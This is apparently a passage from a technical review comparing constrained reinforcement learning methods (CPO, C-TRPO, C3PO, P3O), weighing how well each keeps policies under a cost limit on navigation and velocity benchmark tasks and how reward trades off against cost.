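C3PO met the limit on six tasks but exceeded it by more than CPO did on the other two. Point Push is the only task that clearly supports the argument about reward, since C3PO earned the most there and still complied. On Point Goal and Car Button, its higher reward came with a higher cost. On HalfCheetah and Racecar Circle, it earned 13% less than CPO and its cost ended far below the limit. Milosevic and colleagues report that C3PO consistently earned more than earlier PPO penalty methods, but P3O, one of those methods, earned more than C3PO on three of the four velocity tasks.

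C-TRPO's final costs are also lower here than in its own paper, by up to 8 units, although both papers use the same tasks, limit and number of seeds. The later paper describes C-TRPO with the logarithmic barrier, which may be the reason. This gap between two sets of results for one method is as large as most of the differences between C-TRPO and CPO.

### Smaller errors or a built-in margin

C-TRPO's distance from the cost limit seems to act more as a safety margin than as a better prediction of cost. C-TRPO helped on the velocity tasks, where a policy can stay well below the limit and lose little reward, rather than on the navigation tasks, where CPO's errors are largest. If it worked mainly by reducing those errors, it should have helped most on the navigation tasks.

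C3PO also exceeded the cost limit, ending 13 above it on Point Goal and 28 above it on Car Button. With $w=0.05$ and accurate predictions, a compliant policy would approach the limit without ever crossing it, so either the predictions were badly wrong or the penalty was too weak to enforce the constraint. Milosevic and colleagues used $\kappa=30$ and prove that the penalty gives the same solutions as a strict constraint if $\kappa$ is large enough, but their proof assumes a simpler problem than training a neural network.

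There is some evidence that C-TRPO's reshaped trust region reduces violations beyond what a lower recovery target achieves. Milosevic and colleagues ran CPO and C-TRPO on the eight tasks with and without hysteresis, which lowers that target. Hysteresis made both methods safer and slightly lowered C-TRPO's reward, but C-TRPO without it still had a lower cumulative excess than CPO with it. Shorter steps in directions that raise cost reduce the linearization error in those directions. The ablation averages over all tasks, though, so the velocity tasks may account for most of the difference. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, C-TRPO's cost was higher than CPO's on three of four navigation tasks.

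Unlike a fixed margin, this kind shrinks as training converges. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps and with exact gradients, C-TRPO's policy stays safe and converges to the best compliant policy, so the barrier does not reduce the final reward. A fixed limit of 16 would keep reducing reward even after convergence. In practice, the barrier's strength $\beta$ still affects reward. On the Ant task, reward held up for $\beta$ up to 1 and fell at higher values, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence.

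As with cost shaping, training CPO against a lower limit that leads to the same final cost would distinguish between the two explanations. Neither paper reports this comparison.
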